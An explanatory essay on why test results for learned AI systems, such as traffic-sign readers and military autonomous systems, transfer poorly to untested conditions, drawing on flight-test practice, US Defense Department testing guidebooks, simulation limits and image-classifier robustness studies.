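# Why AI test results often do not carry over to untested conditions

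## What a test result says about untested conditions

Testers check whether a system does what its buyers and regulators require, but they cannot try every condition it will meet in use, so they have to infer from the conditions they tried to the ones they did not. Physics supports that inference for bridges, engines and aircraft. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn their behaviour from data, such as a program that recognises traffic signs in camera images, have no comparable theory behind them. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* gives this as the reason their test results are difficult to interpolate and extrapolate. Developers often respond by testing such systems in as many simulated situations as they can. How much the extra tests help depends on what the tester wants to know about the conditions that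 remain untested.

The *operating domain* of a system is the full range of conditions in which it should work. For a traffic-sign reader, this includes light, weather, distance, viewing angle, dirt on the camera lens and the kinds of sign on a given country's roads. The driving industry calls it the operational design domain, and *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) uses "target application scope" for a closely related idea. A *test point* is one specific set of conditions under which testers tried the system and recorded how it did. To *interpolate* is to infer performance at an untested condition between test points, and to *extrapolate* is to infer it at a condition outside the tested region. If testers photographed signs from angles of 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees, a claim about 14 degrees is an interpolation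 and a claim about 45 degrees is an extrapolation. The distinction is easier to get wrong when several conditions vary at once. A tester who has covered heavy rain by day and dry weather by night has tried both rain and darkness, but not together, so a claim about a rainy night is an extrapolation.

### How flight testers fill in the gaps

Before an airliner enters service, its manufacturer has to supply performance figures, such as the length of runway the aircraft needs, for many combinations of weight, altitude, temperature, wind and flap setting. The manufacturer doesn't test every combination in flight. It calculates many of the figures, on terms that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes.

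The FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018) allows some interpolation for flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. A manufacturer seeking approval for a flap setting that its pilots never flew can read the figures off a curve through flight data from at least four other settings, provided that the wing's other lift devices stay in one configuration throughout. Three settings may be enough if they span a small range and earlier data have already established the shape of the curve.

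Aircraft manufacturers extrapolate takeoff data to airfields at altitudes where they have not tested. Takeoffs need more runway at higher altitudes because the air is thinner. The FAA once let manufacturers extend their takeoff data to airfields up to 6,000 feet above the test site, or 3,000 feet below it, and added 2 percent to the takeoff distance for every further 1,000 feet. It therefore added 6 percent for an airfield 9,000 feet above the test site. The FAA's *Proposed Revisions to Advisory Circular 25-7A* (2001) called this addition arbitrary and proposed dropping it for any manufacturer that modeled engine performance over the whole operating envelope, checked that model against thrust measured in flight, and showed that the engine and aircraft models together matched the results of takeoff, climb and drag tests.

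The case for the change was that an aircraft's basic aerodynamics hardly vary with altitude or temperature, so most of the risk in the extrapolation lies in the engine model, which engineers can test. Under the current guide, the FAA accepts takeoff data from one airfield for any altitude within the operating limits. It still caps the extrapolation of the engine data themselves, typically at 3,000 feet above the highest altitude at which the manufacturer evaluated them. For airports above 8,000 feet, it also asks for a functional test of the cabin pressurisation system, which a model of thrust and drag does not cover.

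The FAA prefers flight tests but may accept a simulation where the flight would be too risky or the conditions too hard to find, as with failures in strong crosswinds. Flight data must validate the simulation for the conditions of interest, but the data need not come from exactly those conditions. The simulation must be more accurate the closer the aircraft comes to missing the requirement.

Taking an aircraft to speeds it has never flown calls for more caution, so test pilots expand its flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes in which it may fly, one step at a time. One danger is flutter, an unstable oscillation that arises when air forces interact with the structure's elasticity and inertia, and that often breaks the airframe. In the procedure described in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995), the crew shakes the structure at each speed, for instance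 by oscillating the control surfaces, and instruments record the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away. Engineers on the ground plot damping against speed, extend the trend to the next test point, and use the result to decide whether the pilot should go on.

The method rests on sound physics, but accidents still happen. A Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during such tests in 1938. Kehoe warns that damping trends from lower speeds do not extrapolate accurately and that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. Testers can also leave out a condition that matters. In one 1950s programme, a crew pulsed the rudder at a certain speed without incident, but small rockets on the same structure set off flutter 5 knots below that speed. In 1986 a Transavia PL12/T-400 passed its initial flutter tests, which relied on control pulses and the turbulence present that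 day. Its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently on a later flight in rough weather.

In *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, Lind (2003) measured how much a physical model adds to flutter prediction. An F-15 fighter carried a wing with an 18-inch span through 21 test points until the wing fluttered and broke at about 460 knots. Lind could then score five prediction methods against the true flutter speed. Four of them fitted curves to flight data alone. Below 350 knots, their predictions scattered widely, and some fits produced no valid speed. The damping measurements showed no trend towards instability until about 350 knots, so curves fitted to the earlier data had no such trend to extrapolate. Once the data included higher speeds, the predictions of all four methods approached the true flutter speed.

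The fifth method, the flutterometer, combined flight data with a theoretical model of the wing. It used the mismatch between the two to estimate how wrong the model might be, then computed the flutter speed for the worst case within that error. This gave a reasonable, cautious estimate almost at once, but the estimate stayed cautious and never reached the true value as more data came in. Lind suggests starting a programme with the flutterometer and relying more on the data-based methods near the limit. The evidence comes from one small wing whose computed flutter speed was very sensitive to slight changes in mass, so the exact margins are a poor guide to those of a full-size aircraft. The early failures have a more general cause, which is that the low-speed data contained no sign of where stability would end.

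### The smoothness assumption

All these practices rest on a belief about how fast performance can change. Write f(t) for performance at a test point t and f(x) for performance at an untested condition x. The belief is then:

|f(x) − f(t)| ≤ L × d

Here d is the distance between the two conditions, in degrees, knots or another suitable unit, and L is the most that performance can change per unit of distance. Mathematicians call a function that obeys such a limit Lipschitz continuous.

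Suppose a sign reader's success rate changes by at most 2 percentage points per degree of viewing angle, and testers measure it every 10 degrees. Every angle in the tested range is then within 5 degrees of a test point, so the success rate there differs from the nearest result by at most 2 × 5 = 10 points. Using the results on both sides narrows the estimate. If the reader scores 90 percent at 20 degrees and 80 percent at 30, its rate at 25 degrees must lie between 80 and 90 percent, and its rate cannot fall below 75 percent anywhere between the two test points. Outside the tested range, there is a test point on only one side, and the possible change from its result grows by 2 points with every degree, reaching 40 points at 20 degrees past the last test point.

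Now suppose a single degree can turn a right answer into a wrong one. L is then 100 points per degree, and the bound at 5 degrees is 500 points. A success rate can only lie between 0 and 100, so the bound excludes nothing. To get back to an error of 10 points, the testers would have to measure every 0.2 degrees. Learned systems can behave this way. Jöckel and colleagues cite large changes in output after small changes in input as a reason it is hard to say when such a system has been tested enough.

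Whether a useful bound is possible depends on what f measures. The answer on one particular sign is either right or wrong, and it may flip between 13 and 14 degrees, which rules out a useful bound for that sign. But different signs flip at different angles, so the share of right answers over several thousand signs may still decline gently as the angle increases. A useful bound on that share therefore remains possible.

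Finding L is harder. Test results can set a lower limit on it. For example, if two scores at angles 10 degrees apart differ by 12 points, L is at least 1.2. But test results cannot show that L is at most 2, because the steepest stretch may lie between the test points or beyond the last of them, as it did for the wing in Lind's experiment. For an aircraft, engineers get the upper limit from equations they have checked on many earlier aircraft. A neural network is also a mathematical function, and one can compute an upper limit on its slope from its internal numbers. For large networks, these limits are usually far too high to be useful, and they apply to changes in pixel values, which nobody knows how to convert neatly into changes of weather or viewing angle.

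### How quickly combinations multiply

So far only one condition has varied. An operating domain with 10 factors, each at 5 levels, has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. With 20 factors, it has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. At one test per second, testing every combination would take 113 days for 10 factors and about 3 million years for 20.

Even a complete grid of tests guarantees less than its size suggests, because the possible shifts from each factor add up. Suppose that each of 10 factors can shift performance by up to 10 points between an untested value and the nearest level on the grid. An untested combination can then differ from its nearest test point by up to 100 points, so the bound again rules nothing out. Reducing the total to 10 points requires spacing the levels of every factor ten times as closely, which multiplies the size of the grid by 10 billion.

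Statisticians have long used the *design of experiments* to reduce the number of runs a test needs. The tester chooses test points so that a small number of them supports an estimate of how each factor affects the result. Fewer runs are enough because the tester assumes these effects have a simple form. For example, if each of 10 factors moves performance up or down along a straight line and factors interact only in pairs, the model has 56 unknown numbers (a baseline, 10 slopes and 45 pairwise terms). In principle, 56 well-chosen runs are enough to estimate them, whereas testing every combination of just two levels per factor takes 1,024. Testers then add runs to average out noise and check for curvature. But if the sign reader fails only when low sun, a wet road and a faded sign coincide, the model has no term for that three-way interaction, and its prediction for that combination can be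 badly wrong however carefully the tester ran the design.

Military testers have tried to extend the method from single factors to whole *scenarios*, which describe a course of events, its surroundings and the other actors involved. Waugh, in *Scenario Design for Verification and Validation, Hardware Testing and Operations Research*, works on the data files that supply a fighter aircraft's sensors with information about what they are likely to meet. Waugh argues that experts bias the tests towards particular solutions when they build large scenarios from the features they consider important, and that designed experiments could give a checkable measure of how much of the space of possible scenarios a test set covers. Classical designs may use too few factors and levels for this purpose. Waugh quotes Sanchez and colleagues, who complain that the statistical literature tends to keep both numbers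 low, which they call counterproductive for simulation experiments given how much computing power is available.

*Coverage* is the share of the operating domain that the tests have reached, by some stated measure, and it can vary greatly with the measure. A thousand different tests on the 10-factor grid reach about 0.01 percent of its combinations. The same thousand can easily include every level of every factor, since five well-chosen tests are enough for that, and their coverage is then 100 percent if levels are counted one at a time. In ordinary software testing, Jöckel and colleagues explain, coverage is the degree to which the tests address a list of selected requirements, so the figure is only as good as the list. If nobody lists snow on traffic signs, one of their examples, its absence from the tests does not lower the score.

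### Average, particular and worst-case performance

Grids and smoothness bounds help a tester who wants to know how the system will do at a given untested condition. A fleet operator may care more about *average performance*, the success rate over the whole operating domain with each condition weighted by how often it occurs in use. These frequencies make up the *operational profile*. A safety regulator may care more about *worst-case performance*, the success rate at the condition where the system does worst. If p(x) is the frequency of condition x, the average is the sum of p(x) × f(x) over all conditions, and the worst case is the smallest f(x). The two can differ greatly. If a sign reader always fails under a condition that makes up one ten-thousandth of its use, and never fails otherwise, its average is 99.99 percent and its worst case is zero.

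The average is by far the easiest of these to establish. The tester draws trials at random from the operational profile and counts the successes. If 950 of 1,000 trials succeed, the estimate is 95 percent, and the usual margin at 95 percent confidence is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about plus or minus 1.4 points. The calculation does not depend on smoothness or the number of factors, so a thousand random trials give the same margin in a domain of 10 factors as in one of 20, even if a single degree of viewing angle can flip every answer.

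Testers of learned components commonly work this way, using a sample that should represent the conditions in which the component will be used. As Jöckel and colleagues note, they can require a level of confidence as well as a level of accuracy, for example 99.9 percent confidence that the true accuracy is at least 95 percent. A score of 950 out of 1,000 would not be enough, because a system with a true accuracy below 95 percent could reach it by luck. The component would need to score about 970.

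A sample of 1,000 trials supports almost no conclusions about rare conditions. A condition that occurs once in 10,000 trials has a 9.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of appearing in the sample. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs about 30,000 trials. Measuring the success rate under that condition with a margin of 1.4 points takes roughly 10 million trials. For the same reason, ordinary driving is a slow way to gather evidence about crashes.

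An average also holds only for the operational profile used to calculate it. Suppose the sign reader identifies 97 percent of signs correctly by day and 77 percent at night, and a tenth of the test images are night scenes. Its average is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 77 = 95 percent. If a delivery firm then installs the same reader in vans that do half their driving after dark, the average falls to 87 percent. A difference between the mix of conditions in the test data and the mix in use is called a *distribution shift*.

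Testers who kept separate scores for day and night, and who know the new mix, can recompute the average. The result is less precise because the night score, based on only 100 of the 1,000 images, has a margin of about 8 points. They cannot do this for a condition with no test images. If snow makes up a tenth of the driving in a new region, and the reader keeps its 95 percent on the rest, its average there could be anywhere from 85.5 to 95.5 percent. The margin of 1.4 points accounts only for chance in which images were sampled, so it does not include the uncertainty about snow.

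The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study of AI testing in the US Air Force, treats it as certain that deployed AI models will encounter conditions missing from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. Test data often have the same gaps, since developers tend to test on data held back from the same collection they used for training. The committee recommends that the Air Force keep testing after deployment: monitor the model's performance, record the conditions under which it behaves unexpectedly, retrain it on them, and evaluate the new version under both old and new conditions. Each round brings the mix of test conditions closer to the mix the model encounters in use, at least until that mix changes again.

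Besides smooth curves, aviation engineers have the advantage of knowing from physics which conditions are most critical, so a few flights in those conditions can establish compliance in milder ones. The FAA requires manufacturers to show compliance at the most critical weight and centre of gravity, and to investigate flying qualities at the most adverse altitude. For tailwinds above 10 knots, it asks for handling tests at 150 percent of the proposed limit, to allow for variable winds and out-of-date wind reports. A manufacturer that wants approval for 14 knots therefore tests at 21, which keeps the tailwinds its customers may accept well within the tested range.

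Nobody has such a map for a traffic-sign reader. Its worst condition might be low sun behind the sign, a sticker across one digit, or a grey afternoon that looks ordinary to a human driver, so testers have to search for it. Any failure they find shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but if they find none, they still don't know how bad it could be unless the domain is small enough to test completely or they have a trustworthy value of L to bound the results between the points they tried.

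## The US Defense Department's 2025 testing guidebooks

The US Department of Defense buys drones, vehicles and sensors that depend partly on learned software, and its test teams have to tell commanders where that software will work. In February 2025, the department's office for developmental testing, which is the testing done during design and construction, published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. In September it added the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, on machines that act in the physical world without continuous human control. The AI guidebook contains the department's argument about untested conditions, and the autonomy guidebook covers remedies in more detail.

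The Defense Department argues that testers can comprehensively test a system with a very large number of possible states only if they can describe its performance envelope (the limits within which it works), interpolate between test points, and extrapolate beyond them. Machine learning has no underlying theory that predicts performance, so testers have no basis for these steps. Small changes in input can also alter a learned system's behaviour unpredictably, and developers keep retraining the models, so testers have no fixed configuration to test. The department concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

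"Comprehensive" here means having a justified estimate for every condition, mostly by inference, since testers of aircraft never try every condition. On its web page about AI testing, the Department of Defense draws a milder conclusion from the same premises, that comprehensive testing has become "challenging" and traditional methods "may be insufficient". This conclusion is easier to defend because some of the premises do not undermine estimates of average performance.

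### What each premise rules out

The Department of Defense warns that a learned system's failures may be scattered across the whole range of operating conditions, and that in most cases no theory predicts where they will be. For a physical system, a few limits usually describe the conditions in which it can operate, such as an aircraft's range of altitudes, range of cruising speeds and permissible weather. Performance changes slowly within those limits, and engineers know the main exceptions. Physics predicts rapid changes near the speed of sound, and human factors research predicts that two-way conversation suffers sharply as the delay on the line approaches 200 milliseconds.

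A commander cannot remember several thousand combinations of light, angle and background the way a pilot can remember a maximum altitude. If no one can describe the range of conditions in which a system works, users cannot tell whether current conditions are safe, and testers cannot find the worst case by testing at the edges of that range. A system that fails in 5 percent of its use has the same average, 95 percent, whether the failures cluster at one edge or occur throughout the range.

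The lack of a predictive theory most weakens claims about a given untested condition. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study for the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, explain this by comparing decision-making systems with aircraft. Aerospace engineers are confident that the factors they vary in a flight test are the ones that drive the aircraft's performance, and the same aerodynamics applies to the next aircraft. Testers of a decision-making system have neither advantage, and they may vary factors that would matter to a person while the system responds to something else.

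Suppose testers try a vehicle recogniser at four distances in three kinds of weather, all on one muddy range, and it finds the trucks at all 12 test points. If the recogniser has learned to respond to tyre tracks, the results hold only for trucks on mud. It may miss a truck on tarmac, even at a distance and in weather that the team tested. Testing at more distances would not reveal the problem. Neither would a smoothness bound, because it limits how much performance changes only along the dimensions that testers measure, and nobody measured the ground. The average remains correct as long as trucks in use leave visible tracks as often as those in the tests did. The worst case becomes harder to find, because the testers have no theory that would lead them to try tarmac.

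Designed experiments let testers run fewer trials, but they are less reliable when a system is sensitive to small changes. According to the Department of Defense, these methods estimate their interpolation errors from the variation at the test points. If a recogniser scores 94, 95 and 96 percent at three neighbouring points, the fitted model predicts similar scores between them, with a small margin of error. The score may drop to 40 percent somewhere between two of the points without any sign of this in the data. The department therefore expects such designs to overestimate how predictable a learned system is and to miss its worst behaviour, though it accepts that they might still characterise the average. For the worst case, it recommends separate tests in which a team tries to make the system fail, using each result to choose the next attempt.

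Even the result at a test point is uncertain. Testers can return to the same range at the same distance and time of day, but the camera will not record exactly the same pixels, and the system may respond differently. Each test point therefore covers a set of slightly different inputs, and testers need repeated trials to estimate the success rate there. If a system succeeds in all ten trials, its true success rate could still be as low as 74 percent at 95 percent confidence, because a system with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

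Retraining affects every kind of claim, including claims about average performance, because a test result describes only the version tested. A new version may do better overall but worse under a condition that the previous version handled well. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the Department of Defense's rules for testing AI under realistic military conditions, notes that several training runs can produce different models even from the same inputs.

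Some systems may also keep learning in use, in which case test results describe them only as they were when tested. The Department of Defense says such learning is not yet widespread. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. Observers might barely notice the change, but it could keep the vehicle off brown ground that it needs to cross. Such a system may also lose nearly all of its original training as it adapts, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

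Retraining is a common practice but not inherent to machine learning, so a programme can avoid this problem by freezing its model. But a frozen model can still be used in conditions nobody tested. Military users often find new uses for their equipment. Aircrews, for example, used the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, against moving vehicles. Similarly, a driverless vehicle designed for clearly marked American roads might have to drive on the left in Britain, or on roads with no markings. The department advises programmes to keep testing after a system enters service, which means paying for test teams and equipment that a conventional programme might have cut by then.

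### Is learned software really different?

Nobody tests ordinary software exhaustively either. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. Ordinary software can also change its behaviour abruptly. A program that brakes when an obstacle is less than 40 metres away will brake at 39 metres but not at 40. If the department can approve ordinary software despite these facts, it is fair to ask why they should count against learned software.

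A programmer wrote the 40 into the code, so a tester can read it, try a distance on each side of it, and infer that the program treats 25 metres like 30. The Department of Defense therefore regards AI that follows hand-written rules as "just software", to which standard test methods apply. But a learned vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of inputs and outputs, so a tester cannot read them to find the distance at which the behaviour changes.

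Still, the important distinction is whether testers understand how a system makes its decisions, and whether the system learned to make them is only a rough guide to that. Porter and colleagues compare a landmine with a sentry robot that shoots enemies who come too close. Testers know what sets off a pressure mine, so they can infer without a trial that it cannot tell a valid target from an invalid one. To make such inferences about the robot, they would need to know how it picks out targets and judges distance. Porter and colleagues also report that proprietary restrictions have already kept testers from seeing how several otherwise transparent systems work. Large conventional programs can behave unexpectedly too, and the department concedes that the discovery of software defects does not follow the usual statistical models of failure.

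The objection is right that incomplete testing is nothing new, but that doesn't give testers of learned systems a way to fill the gaps. Porter and colleagues propose that testers first obtain a model of how the system decides, from its design or from experiments on it, and then check that model before using it to predict untested cases. With a better model, a tester can safely draw broader conclusions from a few trials. Such a model is hard to get for large neural networks.

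### Can testers settle for the average?

A second objection is that random sampling still gives average performance without requiring a theory or smoothness. This is correct, so the department's conclusion is too broad if read as covering every kind of evaluation.

The sample has to represent the expected use, but the Department of Defense acknowledges that metrics for judging whether a data set matches the operating environment are generally lacking. Early in development, programmes will probably have to rely on expert judgement. The department also warns that an ineffective system may appear effective if its training data are unrepresentative and its test data are also unrealistic.

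In war, the enemy helps decide which conditions occur. Suppose a sensor fails only against one type of camouflage, and always fails against it. If that camouflage appears in one encounter in 10,000, the sensor's average success rate is 99.99 percent. If the enemy discovers the weakness and uses that camouflage in half of all encounters, the average drops to 50 percent. An opponent with full control over the conditions could lower the average to the worst-case rate. A military buyer therefore has more reason than a delivery firm to care about failures that were rare in testing.

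To be useful to a commander, an average must also weight each kind of error by its importance to the mission. One of the department's examples is a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999 percent accurate but useless. Another is a chemical weapons detector whose developers are paid for a high detection rate. They would train it with heavy penalties for missed attacks, and it might then raise so many false alarms that troops could not use it.

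### Thousands of simulated cases

The department mainly proposes using simulation to deal with the large number of possible conditions. It quotes a summer study on autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises it on technology, which concluded that conventional testing could not ensure a proper response to every possible input. The board proposed exploring thousands of cases in simulation and measuring performance statistically against the required standard. Testers would then try the real system in corner cases, where unusual or extreme conditions coincide, to check that real and simulated behaviour match across the range of performance.

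Even thousands of test cases cover only a small fraction of the possible ones. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense lists factors relating to weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy action and friendly forces, and estimates that their combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. An autonomous vehicle has to notice fog or a crowd and adjust by itself, so testers must evaluate how it handles conditions that they could once leave to the driver.

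If there are a trillion combinations, 10,000 simulated cases cover one in every 100 million. Such sparse coverage hardly matters for estimating the average failure rate. If testers draw 3,000 cases at random from the expected use and see no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that the simulated failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. But a failure that occurs in one case in a million has only a 1 percent chance of appearing among 10,000 random cases.

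The department is inconsistent about what simulation can achieve. Its AI guidebook calls comprehensive testing infeasible, but its autonomy guidebook says that components with no physical model behind them require comprehensive testing of the whole system. The autonomy guidebook also claims that simulation "ensures comprehensive testing" by addressing all operational conditions and edge cases. Yet the same chapter says simulation should complement live testing, not replace it, and warns that relying on it too much can lead to surprises in real use. Given the department's own count of the combinations, only this more modest view of simulation is credible.

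The department defines coverage as the range of input conditions under which testers understand the system. This is a stricter standard than the share of input combinations tested, because a million unrealistic simulations may add nothing to testers' understanding. The department also asks for both enough test points and realism at each one, but more of either leaves less computing time for the other.

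Automated boundary search is one way to use the available runs better. The software finds conditions where the simulated result changes rapidly and concentrates further runs there. For example, a vehicle might avoid obstacles at low speeds and hit them at high speeds. To locate the change to within about 0.1 km/h, testers would need about 1,000 evenly spaced runs between 0 and 100 km/h. They could instead try 50 km/h, then 75 if the vehicle succeeds or 25 if it fails, and keep halving the remaining interval. Ten runs would narrow it to 100/1,024, or about 0.1 km/h.

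The saving depends on there being only one such change. If the vehicle also fails between 31 and 32 km/h because of a quirk in its software, a search that starts with a success at 50 km/h moves on to higher speeds and misses this failure. Practical tools are more sophisticated, but when they use earlier results to choose the next run, steady successes on either side of a narrow range of failure give no indication that it is there. Surrogate models, which the department recommends for rapid predictions, have the same problem. They are simpler formulas fitted to the results of a slow simulation, so they interpolate between simulated test points and can miss what happens there.

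Boundary search is still useful for finding failures and for deciding where to run scarce live tests. The department notes that the method requires sufficiently representative simulations, since otherwise the boundary it finds may reflect the simulation rather than the vehicle.

### Limiting the damage from a failure

*Runtime assurance* is meant to limit the consequences of failures that tests miss. Designers add a monitor and a backup controller that is less capable than the learned controller but more dependable. While the system runs, the monitor assesses whether the learned controller is reliable. The Department of Defense says the monitor might check whether the current state was rare or absent in training, whether the input or output is outside the range seen in training, and whether a very small change in the input would change the output. If any check raises concern, the system switches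 to the backup.

Adding a monitor and a backup to a learned controller can improve the worst case considerably. If engineers can show that the monitor always intervenes in time and that the backup always keeps an aircraft above a minimum altitude, the aircraft will stay above it whatever the learned controller does, so they don't need to find all of that controller's failures first. In the autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense adds that this protection allows more aggressive exploratory tests, because the backup can recover the vehicle when something goes wrong.

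A poor monitor can increase the total number of errors, however. Suppose a learned controller makes 100 errors in 100,000 decisions. The monitor catches 90 of them, but it also switches to the backup for 2 percent of the correct decisions, or about 2,000. If the backup errs in 5 percent of the cases it receives, it makes about 4 errors in the 90 justified switches and 100 in the unnecessary ones. With the 10 errors that the monitor missed, the total is about 114, which is more than the learned controller made alone. The monitor may still be worthwhile if the backup's errors are unnecessary stops and the learned controller's are collisions. The department therefore wants testers to verify that the monitor correctly identifies when the learned model is dependable and when it is not, that switching happens in time, and that the backup can do the job. They also have to look for new failures caused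 by the parts interacting.

The method also needs a rule that the monitor can check. Altitude is easy to measure, but a rule against firing on ambulances requires a monitor that can recognise them, which may be as hard as the task that led designers to use a learned system. The department lists defining a safety boundary in many dimensions, and checking it in real time, as a significant challenge.

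### Where the simulation has no live data

A simulation replaces the question of how the system performs at an untested condition with the question of how accurate the simulation is there. Write s(x) for simulated performance at condition x and f(x) for real performance. The error of the simulation is then:

e(x) = s(x) − f(x)

Live tests measure e at a few conditions. Testers assume that it stays small everywhere else, which is again interpolation or extrapolation, though it may be safer than inferring f directly. If the simulation runs the system's real software, abrupt changes in the software's behaviour can appear in both s and f and cancel out. But they cancel only if the simulated sensors supply almost the same inputs as the real ones. When a slight change in input can reverse a decision, a small flaw in a simulated image can produce a large error.

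In section 3.3 of its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense describes the problems with testing in simulation. The department wants the simulation to run the actual software on the intended operating system and processors, since anything else may miss important failures. Even then, the simulation may lack some real-world feature that affects the learned model, perhaps one that no human would consider relevant. Errors in the timing of sensor signals can distort the system's behaviour, and randomness in the sensors and machinery is hard to reproduce. More detailed simulations are also slower, so testers can run fewer cases.

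The most serious limit is in the guidebook's footnote 11. According to the footnote, methods for validating a simulation with sparse live data do not work for conditions where live data are absent and the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear, meaning that a small change in conditions can have a disproportionate effect. The department gives a battlefield with many complex threats as an example of a condition that live data may not cover. One page earlier, it gives the same kind of battlefield as an example of what simulation makes it possible to test.

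The footnote therefore weakens the Defense Science Board's plan where testers most need it. Live checks at corner cases can show that the simulation is accurate there, but they support its results elsewhere only if its error changes gradually between those cases. For a learned system, testers need separate evidence that it does. Simulated failures remain useful because engineers can investigate their causes and sometimes reproduce them on a range. A simulated success under conditions with no live data is much weaker evidence.

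The department suggests combining live tests with a series of increasingly detailed simulations, using the more detailed ones to check the simpler ones. This could save a great deal of computing time, but testers would still need live data to confirm that the most detailed simulation matches reality. The department also says in the guidebook that current simulations are not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions.

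### Which of this is binding

Both guidebooks are advisory. The Department of Defense says the autonomy guidebook is not a directive. It also says on its testing office's web page that formally approved policy on developmental testing of AI more generally is not yet available, and refers readers to the AI guidebook in the meantime.

Binding rules also apply alongside the guidebooks. DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires realistic testing. It also requires senior officials to review a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. After initial operational tests, any further change to the weapon requires appropriate testing to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. A separate instruction requires the department to verify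 and validate every simulation that supports its decisions, and to accredit it for a specific intended use. For example, a simulation accredited for testing a missile's flight would need a new accreditation before testers used it to judge how the missile recognises targets.

The Department of Defense manual on realistic testing, in effect since 9 December 2024, also requires independent test data. The data must not include any examples that developers used for training or for their own tests, and testers may not share the data with developers. Otherwise a developer could improve the score by tuning the model to the test. The data must include examples unlike those in training, and testing must continue once the system is in operation.

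Such rules address a gap that a National Academies committee found in the Air Force and described in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The committee reported that the service tested AI largely through procedures devised for each project and had no service-wide group of AI experts. Most of the projects it reviewed had followed sound commercial practice, but their methods were inconsistent and would not scale. The committee concluded that the Air Force could not then successfully incorporate AI into its systems.

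The 2024 manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Until test procedures for them mature, it does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A drone controller trained by reinforcement learning therefore falls outside the manual, although the directive still applies if the drone is an autonomous weapon.

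## Image recognition under changed viewpoints and settings

The Department of Defense expects a learned system's failures to be scattered across its operating domain, with no theory to show where they are. Image recognition is a good field in which to check this, because a researcher can change only one condition, such as the viewing angle, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have found many failures this way, close to conditions that the same system handled well. But others have found that average accuracy on new images is often predictable.

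### Rotating a school bus

In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues tested Inception-v3, a Google image classifier that picks one of 1,000 labels for each picture. It correctly labelled about 77 percent of pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The team bought detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck. A graphics program could draw each object at any position and angle against a plain background.

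To test whether the classifier would make errors just because computer drawings look artificial, the team first drew each object upright from 36 familiar views, with 12 directions 30 degrees apart at each of three distances. The classifier named 83 percent of these drawings correctly, slightly better than its score on real photographs. The team then chose positions and rotations at random. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09 percent of these poses.

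That figure weights every pose equally, including a school bus upside down in the distance. It therefore does not estimate the failure rate a driver would see, which depends on the operational profile. The pattern of the errors is more informative. Confident errors were spread almost evenly over every angle and position, while correct answers clustered around a few angles and small distances from the camera. The Department of Defense warns about errors scattered in this way.

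In another experiment, the team took 100 poses of each object that the classifier had recognised and changed one angle or coordinate at a time to 100 random new values. Changing only the pitch (tipping the object forwards or backwards) made the classifier fail 83 percent of the time. Moving the object sideways did the least harm, but still caused failures in 42 percent of trials.

The team also recorded the smallest change that caused an error. This was typically 8.02 degrees for pitch, 9.17 degrees for roll (tilting sideways) and 10.31 degrees for yaw (turning about the vertical axis). A sideways shift of 2 pixels or a 5.4 percent change in the area the object took up in the image was also typically enough. Since each figure comes from only 100 random values, a finer search might find errors even closer to the starting pose. A tester who checks yaw every 30 degrees, as the team did for the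 familiar views, can easily miss an error that begins 10 degrees from a correct result.

Averaging over many objects did little to even out these errors, because the classifier failed on similar objects in the same poses. It misclassified all 15 four-wheeled vehicles in 83 percent of the poses the team sampled.

Retraining greatly reduced errors only on the objects used for training. When the team retrained AlexNet, an older classifier, on poses that had caused errors, its error rate on random poses of the 30 training objects fell from 99.67 to 6.7 percent. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81 to 89.2 percent. A developer who tested the retrained classifier only on the 3D models used for training would think the problem was nearly solved.

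### Shifting an image by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how a one-pixel shift, the smallest possible change of position, affected six networks. They made two versions of each of 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, one shifted by a pixel relative to the other, and counted how often the network's top-ranked label changed. People cannot see the difference between the two versions. The researchers did not search for shifts that would cause errors.

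How often the label changed depended on how the researchers prepared the images. When they cut a random square from the photograph, as developers do in training, and moved the square by one pixel, the label changed for about 6 percent of images in most of the networks. When they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a larger black background and moved it by one pixel, the rate rose to around 20 percent for several networks and nearly 30 percent for the worst network.

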